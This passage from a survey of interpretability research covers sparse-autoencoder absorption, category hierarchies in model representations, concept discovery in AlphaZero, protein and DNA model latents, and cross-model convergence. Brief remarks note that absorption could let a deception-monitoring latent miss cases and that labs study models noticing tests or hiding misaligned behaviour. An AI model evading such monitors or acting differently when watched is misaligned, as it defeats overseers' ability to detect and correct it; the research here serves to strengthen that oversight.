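Some latents in larger SAEs are more specific versions of a latent in a smaller SAE. This is called splitting, and it can be harmless. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L", which together still cover all words that start with the letter.

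A more serious problem is absorption, where a general latent stops activating on some examples of its concept. Paulo and Belrose mention a general latent for "starts with L" next to a specific one for the word "lion". Suppose the network represents "starts with L" as (1, 0) and "lion" as (0, 1), so the activations for the word "lion" are (1, 1). With one latent for each concept, the strengths add up to 2. But if the lion latent has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can reproduce these activations by itself with a strength of 1.41. This lowers the loss, so the "starts with L" latent still activates on "lamp" and "lake" but not on "lion".

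Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in an SAE with four planted features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only with a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation.

In Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to mean "starts with S" but was inactive for "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction contained a small part of the "starts with S" direction. Removing this latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but removing only the part outside the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect. The model therefore still represented the first letter of "short", but through the latent for the word instead of the one that seemed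 to stand for the letter.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds published by other researchers, and changing an SAE's size or its number of active latents did not eliminate it. No latent identified first letters as well as an ordinary linear probe. Someone monitoring a deception latent could therefore miss cases that a more specific latent had absorbed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of related concepts.

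### The network's concepts and the world

Whether latents match the network's concepts is separate from whether those concepts match the world. For example, the skin classifier that relied on rulers was wrong to treat them as a sign of disease, but an accurate SAE for that network should still have a latent for rulers. Removing that latent should make the network less likely to call a lesion malignant.

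A latent can have an accurate description without matching any concept the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many latents still received descriptions that predicted their activity well, probably because random weights preserve information about the words in the input. These latents matched real patterns in text, but they did not recur across SAEs trained with different random seeds. Comparing seeds therefore revealed a problem that was not apparent from the descriptions.

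A clear description of a latent is weak evidence that the network uses it or that it matches the world. Researchers need interventions to show the first and an independent reference, such as the biological databases in a later section, to show the second. Facts about the world also do not always settle which feature list is right for a network. For example, Einstein, scientists and Germany are all real, so only tests on the network can show whether it represents Einstein as one concept or as a combination of concepts such as scientist and Germany.

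### Use in AI laboratories

The laboratories that did much to develop SAEs now rely on them less. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it can measure progress directly. The team had spent most of 2024 on SAEs, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In a later study of how models behave when they notice they are being tested, the much simpler method of subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another worked.

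Anthropic still uses SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a version in June that averages over whole turns of a conversation. But the company wrote in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that the outputs of such tools remain hard to read, and it has developed a method that describes activations in ordinary text (see the section on audits). In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus from breaking networks down into interpretable components to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

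## Category trees and the relations between concepts

Sparse autoencoders produce lists of concepts without the relations between them, such as that every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal. A network might identify dogs and trucks almost perfectly, yet represent dogs as closer to trucks than to wolves. This would hardly affect its accuracy on familiar photographs, but it could lead to strange predictions about an animal that was not in its training data.

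To test relations, researchers need a reference structure that contains them. Most use category trees that people have already written down. WordNet, a database of English words, links each meaning to more general ones, so "owl" leads to "bird", then "animal", then "organism".

### Passing probabilities up a tree

In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) compare such trees with a network's uncertainty. They assume that a network most often confuses the concepts it treats as similar. They match each possible output to a place in the tree. Then, for each input, they take the probability the network assigns to each output and add it to every category above that output, so "dog" receives the total for all breeds.

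At each level, they calculate the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the probability of each category at that level. Entropy is zero when one category has all the probability, and highest when the probability is spread evenly. The "abstraction match" is the fall in entropy from one level to the next one up, averaged over many inputs.

Suppose a classifier mislabels two photographs of beagles, each with 60 per cent confidence. The entropies here use base-2 logarithms.

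| | Beagle | Poodle | Pickup truck | All dogs | All trucks | Entropy, lower level | Entropy, upper level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Photo 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

An accuracy score counts these errors equally. But the uncertainty about the first photograph disappears one level up the category tree, because the network assigns nearly all its probability to "dog". The uncertainty about the second photograph remains, so the tree does not explain it.

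The method needs only a network's outputs, but it provides no information when the network is certain. If the network assigns all the probability to "beagle", the entropy is zero at every level, whatever relations the network represents.

### Errors in the network, the data and the tree

Boggust and colleagues first applied the method to a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The data set comes with a tree that sorts the classes into 20 groups of five. The network was right about 68 per cent of the time. For nearly half of the images, it was confident in one class or at least one group, and these images accounted for only 18 per cent of its mistakes. Half of the mistakes came from images where it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts.

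Some groups matched the network's behaviour well. For images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping the classes as "people" removed 74 per cent of the uncertainty. A random tree would remove very little, because two given classes would share a group only about 4 per cent of the time.

Other groups matched poorly, partly because of how the tree is built. Every group must have exactly five members, so CIFAR-100 splits vehicles into "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2" with no clear principle. The tree also puts sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals. For one image, the network split its probability among all three animals. Under this tree, that counts as a serious confusion, although gills and blowholes are barely visible in a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. Boggust and colleagues suggest that someone who needs biological categories should train on better images, while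 someone who only needs visual ones could redraw the tree.

In a second study, researchers examined how specific a language model's answers are. Earlier benchmarks compared two correct answers, such as "Alberta" and "Canada" for the location of a ski resort. The researchers used WordNet to extend the comparison for occupations to more than 1,500 concepts on nine levels. In one case, a model's top answer for a composer was "photographer", but it gave all of its probability to kinds of artist, so it was right at a more general level. The researchers also found pairs of occupations, such as lawyer and painter, that WordNet's tree does not explain, and suspected that these came from words appearing together in the training data.

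For questions about locations, the larger of two BERT models gave the specific answer a higher probability than the general one 42 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 97 per cent when Boggust and colleagues compared the specific answer and everything below it with everything above it. But the sets can differ in size, and a larger set is more likely to contain the most probable word.

The third study examined a data set instead of a network. Hospital staff label patient records with codes from ICD-9, a classification of diseases by the World Health Organization with about 21,000 entries on seven levels. Two professional coders and two managers from national health organisations examined the labels of 3,372 records. They found that codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions, such as unspecified anaemias, often appeared together. Good coders ask the doctor for details before they use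 such a code, so a network trained on these records could learn bad coding practice. But these catch-all codes are a known weakness of the human hierarchy itself, and the World Health Organization made the codes more specific in the next edition.

The two studies show that the method can find faults in all three places. But only seven experts took part, and Boggust and colleagues did not compare their method with existing tools, so the studies do not show that it finds faults more reliably.

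### Hierarchy as right angles

Outputs are an indirect way to study relations. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for the tree in the vectors a language model uses to choose its next word. A model ends its computation with one vector for the text so far, λ, and has a fixed output vector, γ, for every token. It gives each token *y* the weight

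exp(λ · γ(*y*))

and divides by the total of all weights to get a probability. The dot stands for multiplying matching components and adding up the results.

Adding a vector *v* to λ multiplies the weight of each token *y* by exp(*v* · γ(*y*)). A good vector for "animal" should make all animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "owl". It must therefore have the same dot product with the vector of every animal word, and Park and colleagues show that one can set its dot product with the vectors of all other words to zero.

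For example, suppose every mammal word has the output vector (1, 1), every bird word has (1, −1) and all other words have (0, 0). The vector for "animal" is then (1, 0), because its product is 1 with mammals and birds and 0 with everything else. The vector for "mammal" is (1, 1), with a product of 2 for mammals and 0 for birds. Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" leaves (0, 1), which is orthogonal (at right angles) to "animal". So "mammal" consists of "animal" plus a separate part that distinguishes mammals from other animals. Park and colleagues prove that this holds for every category inside a larger one, if such exact vectors exist. The difference between two siblings, such as mammal and bird, is also orthogonal to their parent.

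They tested this on Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and output vectors with 2,048 components. They first "whitened" the vectors, rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Without this step, the right angles did not appear. They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

For each noun category, the researchers estimated a vector from 70 per cent of the words and measured how strongly the vectors of the remaining words pointed along it. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for other words. The unseen members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, unseen members also scored close to 0. Gemma's output vectors therefore contain category directions that also fit members not used to estimate them. The results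 were similar for verbs and for Llama 3 8B.

Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding a parent direction to λ. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" multiplied the odds of an animal word relative to a plant word by about 170 on average, but left the average odds of reptiles relative to mammals almost unchanged. The odds for individual pairs of mammals and reptiles still typically changed by a factor of about three. Part of this success follows from the estimation method, because it favours directions along which a category's words score alike, and the test used the same words as the estimation.

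The cosine similarity between each parent and the difference between child and parent was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, as the theory predicts.

### Right angles in random categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such right angles appear almost everywhere. They repeated the analysis with categories of emotions, nonsense categories made of random objects, and random output vectors from an untrained model. The plots looked much like those for animals.

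They attribute this to random directions in a high-dimensional space being nearly orthogonal anyway, and to whitening, which pushes the vectors further towards right angles. They similarly argue that almost any few vectors in so many dimensions form the corners of a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as Park and colleagues found for sibling concepts such as mammal, bird and fish.

This explains why the difference between two siblings is orthogonal to their parent, since unrelated vectors would give the same result. But it doesn't explain the main result. If a parent and a child are unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles, the difference between child and parent has a cosine similarity of −0.71 with the parent, so the two are not orthogonal.

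Nested categories offer a better explanation for the right angle. Suppose the words "dog", "sandwich", "France" and "diamond" have perpendicular output vectors of length 1. A nonsense parent category contains all four words, and its child contains the first two. If each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, the parent is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the child is (½, ½, 0, 0). The child minus the parent is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and its dot product with the parent is 0. The two are perpendicular because the parent's average includes the child's words.

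Park replied to the critics with new comparisons in the revised paper. With a random category as the parent, the cosine similarity was far from 0, as the calculation for unrelated vectors suggests. With shuffled output vectors, it was close to 0, which confirms that nesting alone can produce the result. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from a separate random 70 per cent of its words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The right angles remained for the real vectors but disappeared for the shuffled ones, where the similarity fell to about −0.2.

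Park also disputed the example of joy and sadness. Golechha and colleagues had expected opposite emotions to point in opposite directions and objected that the two appeared orthogonal. Park replied that their plot did not include a separately estimated vector for joy, and that with one, the similarity between joy and sadness was 0.22. A positive value fits the theory, because both are emotions and should share a component, just as mammals and birds share "animal".

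The new comparisons answer the objection that the result is purely an effect of high dimensions or nesting, but they add less to the earlier evidence than they seem to. The test on unseen words had already shown that a parent's vector has the same product with words that were not used to estimate it, and the right angle largely follows from this. That test is also easier to interpret.

### Category trees from word counts

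The right angles may also have a simple origin. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words closer in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text more often. On average, this tendency falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in the tree.

Suppose a category tree has two branches, plants (flower and tree) and animals (bird and fish), and the co-occurrence score of two words halves with every step between them. Two words in the same branch are two steps apart, and two words in different branches are four steps apart.

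| | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree | 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| Fish | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Word embeddings learned from such a table represent its strongest patterns first. To find a pattern's strength, we can give each word a number and multiply the table by that list. The list (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates plants from animals, comes back 18 times as large, because 16 + 4 − 1 − 1 = 18. The list (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates flowers from trees, comes back only 12 times as large. The embeddings therefore separate the main branches more strongly than the smaller ones. (A pattern that treats all four words alike is stronger still, at 22, but says nothing about the branches.)

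Nava and Wyart proved that this order from coarse to fine holds for larger regular trees. They then sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from WordNet for each starting word. Both simple word embeddings and Gemma-2B's output vectors matched the predicted patterns much better than they did when the researchers shuffled the words.

Nava and Wyart also applied Park and colleagues' test to artificial vectors calculated only from the fitted decline in co-occurrence. The differences between child and parent vectors were again nearly orthogonal to the parent vectors, while shuffling the parents gave clearly different results. They conclude that the geometry does not require a special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

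The geometry is not trivial, because the model has learned real relations between words. Random text would not produce the right tree, just as random counts would not produce the map of cities in the earlier example. But Park and colleagues' method works only for the final layer, so it cannot show whether the model relies on the fact that every dog is a mammal when it answers a question about dogs.

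### Agreement with people and agreement with the world

WordNet and ICD-9 record categories that people have agreed on. Researchers can also ask people directly how concepts are related. In an odd-one-out task, for instance, people see three things and pick the one that fits least with the other two. To get a network's choice, researchers pair the two items with the most similar activations and take the third. They can then count how often this matches people's choices.

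Another approach is to have people rate words on scales, such as good to bad, and compare the ratings with the words' positions along matching directions in a model. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale, which are substantial given that people's ratings are noisy.

Survey ratings on different scales were highly correlated, and the corresponding directions in the model were correlated less strongly, but still substantially. The paper interprets these small departures from right angles between the directions as part of the words' meaning. This is a reason to be careful with whitening, which could remove real relations between concepts along with noise. But the paper notes that the correlations may come from the particular words in the vocabulary instead of the directions themselves.

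High agreement with people does not guarantee that a network's categories match the world. Given a shark, a dolphin and a cow, someone going by appearance would pick the cow as the odd one out, while someone going by ancestry would pick the shark, because dolphins and cows are both mammals. Picking the shark would lower a network's score against judgements based on appearance and raise it against an evolutionary tree. Both groupings reflect real similarities, since sharks and dolphins have similar shapes and live in the sea.

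People also disagree about categories, and a fixed tree hides this. Boggust and colleagues point out that doctors develop different categories through their training and experience, and that formal hierarchies favour knowledge that is easy to write down. Strict categories also leave out degrees of membership. A schnauzer seems a much better example of a dog than a wolf does, even under a definition that includes both.

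The right standard depends on what the system is for. A system that follows instructions has to interpret "fish" as people do, even when their usage is loose. A system that predicts which animals share a disease may do better with categories based on ancestry, and if it finds a better grouping than the accepted one, a test of agreement with people will count the improvement as an error. Boggust and colleagues' method can locate such a disagreement, but someone still has to work out whether the model or the accepted grouping is wrong. The rule that every group in CIFAR-100 has five members is enough to settle this for the two vehicle groups, but sharks and dolphins require evidence about anatomy or descent that the photographs don't contain.

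## Chess and biology, where experts may lack the concept

Human labels can be incomplete, which lowers a network's score when it detects something real that nobody has labelled. Suppose a protein database records a certain binding site in 20 proteins, and a latent activates on 30 proteins, including 18 of those 20. According to the database, 60 per cent of the latent's detections are correct. If 10 of the other 12 proteins also have the site but nobody has recorded it, the true figure is 28 out of 30, or 93 per cent. If biologists have no name for what the latent detects, it matches no label in the database and looks like noise.

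Researchers therefore look for evidence that doesn't depend on the labels. In chess, they can check whether an idea helps another player find strong moves. In biology, they can consult a second database or run an experiment.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search procedure then uses these outputs to explore possible continuations.

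McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether AlphaZero's network contains the concepts that people use. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written formulas for concepts such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote formulas for 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, for every layer and many stages of the network's training.

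Many probes scored poorly on the raw input and on the untrained network, and improved sharply after about 32,000 of the 1 million training steps. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the result from the difference in piece counts alone. After 128,000 steps, the piece weights in this prediction were close to the values that chess books give.

However, agreement with one human formula, Stockfish's measure of threats, rose and then fell as AlphaZero became stronger. The material score, which adds up the value of the pieces, also became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

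Where the probes' values differed most from the labels, some of those values may have been better than the labels. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave this out because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so the researchers suspect that its network has to account for the possible capture.

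These probes can find a concept only if someone has written a formula for it. Their scores typically stopped improving after the tenth of 20 layers, so the later layers may compute something else. When the researchers broke the activations down into patterns without using labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

### Finding a concept and teaching it

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people lack. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which predicts a score of about 61 per cent in a match between them. Any difference between the two versions reflects something AlphaZero learned late in training.

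For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it chooses and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept is more strongly present along the chosen line, and looked for a direction *v* that satisfies

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

at every step *t*. Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations after *t* moves of the chosen and the rejected line. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Among the directions that fit, the method picks the one whose components have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero.

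Suppose a layer has two units. The chosen line gives activations of (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the rejected line gives (1, 1) and then (2, 3). The direction (1, 0) fits, because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second step, where 2 is less than 3. (A list of zeros would also satisfy the inequality, so in practice the chosen line has to win by some margin.)

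In their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the researchers first checked this approach on concepts with known labels. The directions ranked unseen examples correctly 99 per cent of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92 per cent for strategic themes and 76 per cent for Stockfish's formulas.

A direction found from one position may be useless in others, so the next step tests whether it can be taught. Schut and colleagues collected other positions where the same direction separates the chosen line from a rejected one. Their student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of them and tested it on the rest. A copy of the student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of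 the candidate concepts.

The last filter tests for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. In the layer they used most, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human ones 7,857. They kept a concept only if a mixture of directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than a mixture of the same number from human games, whatever that number was. This removed another 27.1 per cent. The filter measures only what occurs in games, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could still pass.

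### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught the remaining concepts to four of the world's best players, using puzzles instead of descriptions. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
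|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, then retreated it to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards.

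Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because changes in this pattern that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. With an error of 0.32, the gain would still be more than two and a half times as large as the error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

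It is less clear that the players learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that after studying a dozen surprising solutions, the players may have just looked harder for surprising moves, but they reply that players at this level already search for such moves. A control group could settle the question by studying AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts and then solving the same final puzzles. The experiment with the student network included such a comparison, but the one with people did not. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

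A concept can also be useful in standard chess but not beyond it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard positions. It studies a different network, which plays standard chess at grandmaster level but drops close to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order. Testing AlphaZero's concepts on Chess960 positions would show how much they depend on familiar arrangements.

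### Matching protein latents to a database

Biologists have no equivalent of a stronger chess player, but they have large databases. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and protein language models learn to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the six layers of a small protein language model, ESM-2, with 10,240 latents per layer. It then compared the latents with 433 concepts, including binding sites and common structural parts, from Swiss-Prot, a database that experts review.

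Their match rule combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of the amino acids activating a latent that carry the label. Recall, *R*, is the share of labelled regions in which the latent activates at least once. The combined score is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and a latent matches a concept if F1 exceeds 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

Counting recall by region instead of by amino acid makes a large difference. One latent activates on just two positions in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long, and never outside it. Its recall would be 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02 if every amino acid counted separately, but both are 1 when recall is counted by region. The rule is also lenient, because a latent that activates in every labelled region passes even if only slightly more than a third of its activations fall inside those regions.

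Up to 2,548 autoencoder latents per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the model's own units. The latents covered up to 143 concepts, compared with 15 for the units. The larger number of latents can't explain the whole result, although it does give them more chances to match a concept. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders of the same size, no latents matched the biological concepts, though hundreds matched single types of amino acid.

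*RumiFold* (2026) includes a similar comparison for a language model that predicts protein structures. Swiss-Prot provided labels for 13.7 per cent of the latents, compared with 1.1 per cent for an untrained list. Most of the labelled latents detect a family of proteins or one of their parts.

### What an unmatched latent may mean

Fewer than 20 per cent of the *InterPLM* latents match a label in the Swiss-Prot database. Some of the rest may be artefacts of the autoencoder, like the latents that change with the random seed. Others may represent real structure that the database describes differently or leaves out.

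The database's categories may be too narrow, for example. Three latents matched the label for the barrel-shaped part of one family of receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The two with lower scores also respond to such barrels in many other proteins, so their scores are reduced for detecting a broader category that is just as real. Another latent responds to a spiral structure that has no Swiss-Prot label. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) examines whether some latents correspond to such local shapes, which would require labels based on geometry.

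A database entry may also be missing. One latent activates on a single amino acid in a pattern called the Nudix box. Of the proteins that activated it strongly, all but one had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and a second database, InterPro, lists the motif for the exception. Simon and Zou found a similar omission for a family of enzymes. They also describe a third latent that suggests binding sites neither database confirms, which they say need further work. Their paper gives no laboratory evidence for these predictions, and a few examples do not show how often a mismatch is a discovery.

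Language models can describe latents that have no database label. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 latents and predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. Its predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the true values. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses GPT-5's descriptions of all 16,384 latents for a larger protein model. A method that describes every latent can't by itself separate noise from new biology. Some latents predict a protein's properties but have no known function, and Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat these as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

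Interventions can at least show that the model uses a latent. Simon and Zou increased the activation of latents for a repeating pattern in which every third amino acid is glycine. Doing this at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Increasing the activation of latents for glycine in general did not have this effect.

### Viral DNA in bacterial genomes

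*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a model of DNA trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. Its developers found a latent associated with prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. According to ScienceBlog, other latents correspond to the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out.

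*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the prophage latent on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The latent activated cleanly on the prophages in some genomes but was noisy in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636 after the researchers smoothed and filtered the signal. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored 0.11 higher than the classifier. The latent therefore tracks prophages better than chance, but less reliably than a few clean examples would suggest.

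Lindsey and colleagues also reviewed apparent false alarms by hand. They checked all 305 regions that had no recorded prophage but that the classifiers for at least two of the DNA models in their study had flagged.

| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely virus | 22 |
| Possible virus | 92 |
| Weak viral signal | 113 |
| Other mobile DNA | 47 |
| Unlikely virus | 31 |

Only 7 per cent of the detections were likely to be entries missing from the database, and only 10 per cent were unlikely to be viral. Much of the rest seems to be DNA that moves between genomes and resembles a prophage. The models may have learned a broader category than the one in the database, or may be unable to tell similar categories apart. Comparing the detections with labels for mobile DNA in general would help distinguish these explanations.

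Researchers can also test a model's output in the laboratory. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* (2025) uses Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2. Bacterial genes with related functions often lie close together, so a stretch of DNA around known genes can prompt the model to write a new gene with a related function. If the new gene works in a cell, the model has captured something about function that does not depend on any database label. But this evidence is about the whole model and does not show which latent, if any, represents the function.

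### Cell models and simple baselines

Biological data can also make a model appear to know more than it does. scGPT learned from measurements of how active each gene is in single cells. These measurements vary partly because cells differ and partly because of technical noise, which is greater when the sequencing machine reads less material from a cell. Garg tested whether scGPT separates the two, by probing for a quantity that depends on both:

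*T* = log Σ 1 / (1/*d*ᵢ + *b*)

Here *d*ᵢ is the sequencing depth for cell *i*, *b* is the gene's real variation between cells, and the sum runs over all cells. If 1/*d* is 10, raising *b* from 0 to 1 changes a cell's term only from 0.10 to 0.09. If 1/*d* is 0.1, the same rise changes it from 10 to 0.9. In shallow data, sequencing depth alone can therefore predict the target well, without any biological information.

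Garg used the score from depth alone as the floor. He estimated *b* from one half of the cells and took the model's inputs from the other half, to keep the ceiling from just recalculating the target. On one data set the probe's R² was 0.81 and the floor was 0.60, so the probe recovered 57 per cent of the headroom. On another its R² was 0.57 and the floor was 0.13, so it recovered 52 per cent. Because these figures imply similar ceilings, about 0.97 and 0.98, most of the difference between the raw scores comes from the floors. Across four data sets, scGPT recovered 28 to 57 per cent of the headroom, which suggests that it represents only part of the real variation.

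*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined the attention patterns of scGPT and a similar model, Geneformer. The patterns reflect interactions between proteins in the early layers and gene regulation in the later ones. But they scored 0.70 at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while simple statistics about individual genes scored 0.81 to 0.88. Adding the attention patterns' links between pairs of genes to those statistics did not improve the predictions, and removing the attention heads associated with regulation did not make predictions worse.

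A later study of the same two models, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about their latents. Genes that are active in the same cells often belong to the same biological process, so a model can match many database entries by learning which genes are active together. To predict the effect of switching a gene off, it would also have to learn which genes control which others.

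## Agreement between separately trained models

Researchers can't confirm most concepts with databases or laboratory tests, so some compare networks with each other instead. If networks with different training data and designs learn the same concepts, the most likely common cause seems to be the world that produced the data. Similarly, two astronomers who have never met but draw the same star chart have probably both looked at the sky, though they may have copied the same older chart. The argument therefore depends on ruling out other common causes.

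### Natural abstractions

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) starts from the physical claim that a short summary of a system usually contains everything about it that matters far away. In a box of gas, collisions between molecules soon scramble the details, so only the energy, the volume and the number of molecules still help with predictions. Similarly, one needs to know a gear's angle of rotation, but not the positions of its atoms, to predict the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth also claims that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that a wide variety of learners will find and use roughly the same ones.

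In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the weaker version, the world offers a manageable number of useful abstractions, so a learner that collects enough of them will also have the human ones. In the stronger version, there is only one natural set, and people and machines both end up with it. The reader accepts the weaker version but doubts the stronger one, because languages, cultures and rival schools of science divide up the same phenomena differently even though human brains are nearly alike. Another commenter mentions traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by the position of a third island that may be imaginary and that some anthropologists took for an emergency harbour.

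The reply is that natural abstractions form a discrete set, and different people use different members of it. Islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, but if they acquire one, it will be the same concept everyone else has, not a slightly different one. A discrete set would also explain why people can learn what a word means from a few examples.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

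Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whether they learn from images or text. They expect this because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and training favours simple solutions.

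They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one sentence. Some common training methods make the similarity of two items *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to

log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) · *P*(*b*)) ]

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is how often the two occur close together. If each occurs 10 per cent of the time and both occur together 4 per cent of the time, the ratio is 4. Two pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences, so a vision network and a language network learn the same similarities. This extends the earlier argument about city names and word counts to images. Real pictures and sentences do not match one to one, though. No caption conveys everything about a solar eclipse, and no photograph expresses a belief in free speech.

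The activations of two networks have different lengths and no common axes, so researchers can't compare them directly. Huh and colleagues instead compare neighbours. For each item, they list the *k* items with the most similar activations in each network, then calculate the share of items that the two lists have in common. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give the vision model photographs and the language model their captions. Here is an example with five items and *k* = 2.

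| Item | Neighbours in vision model | Neighbours in language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | wolf, sled | poodle, sled | 0.5 |
| Wolf | husky, sled | husky, lamb | 0.5 |
| Poodle | lamb, husky | husky, wolf | 0.5 |
| Lamb | poodle, wolf | wolf, poodle | 1 |
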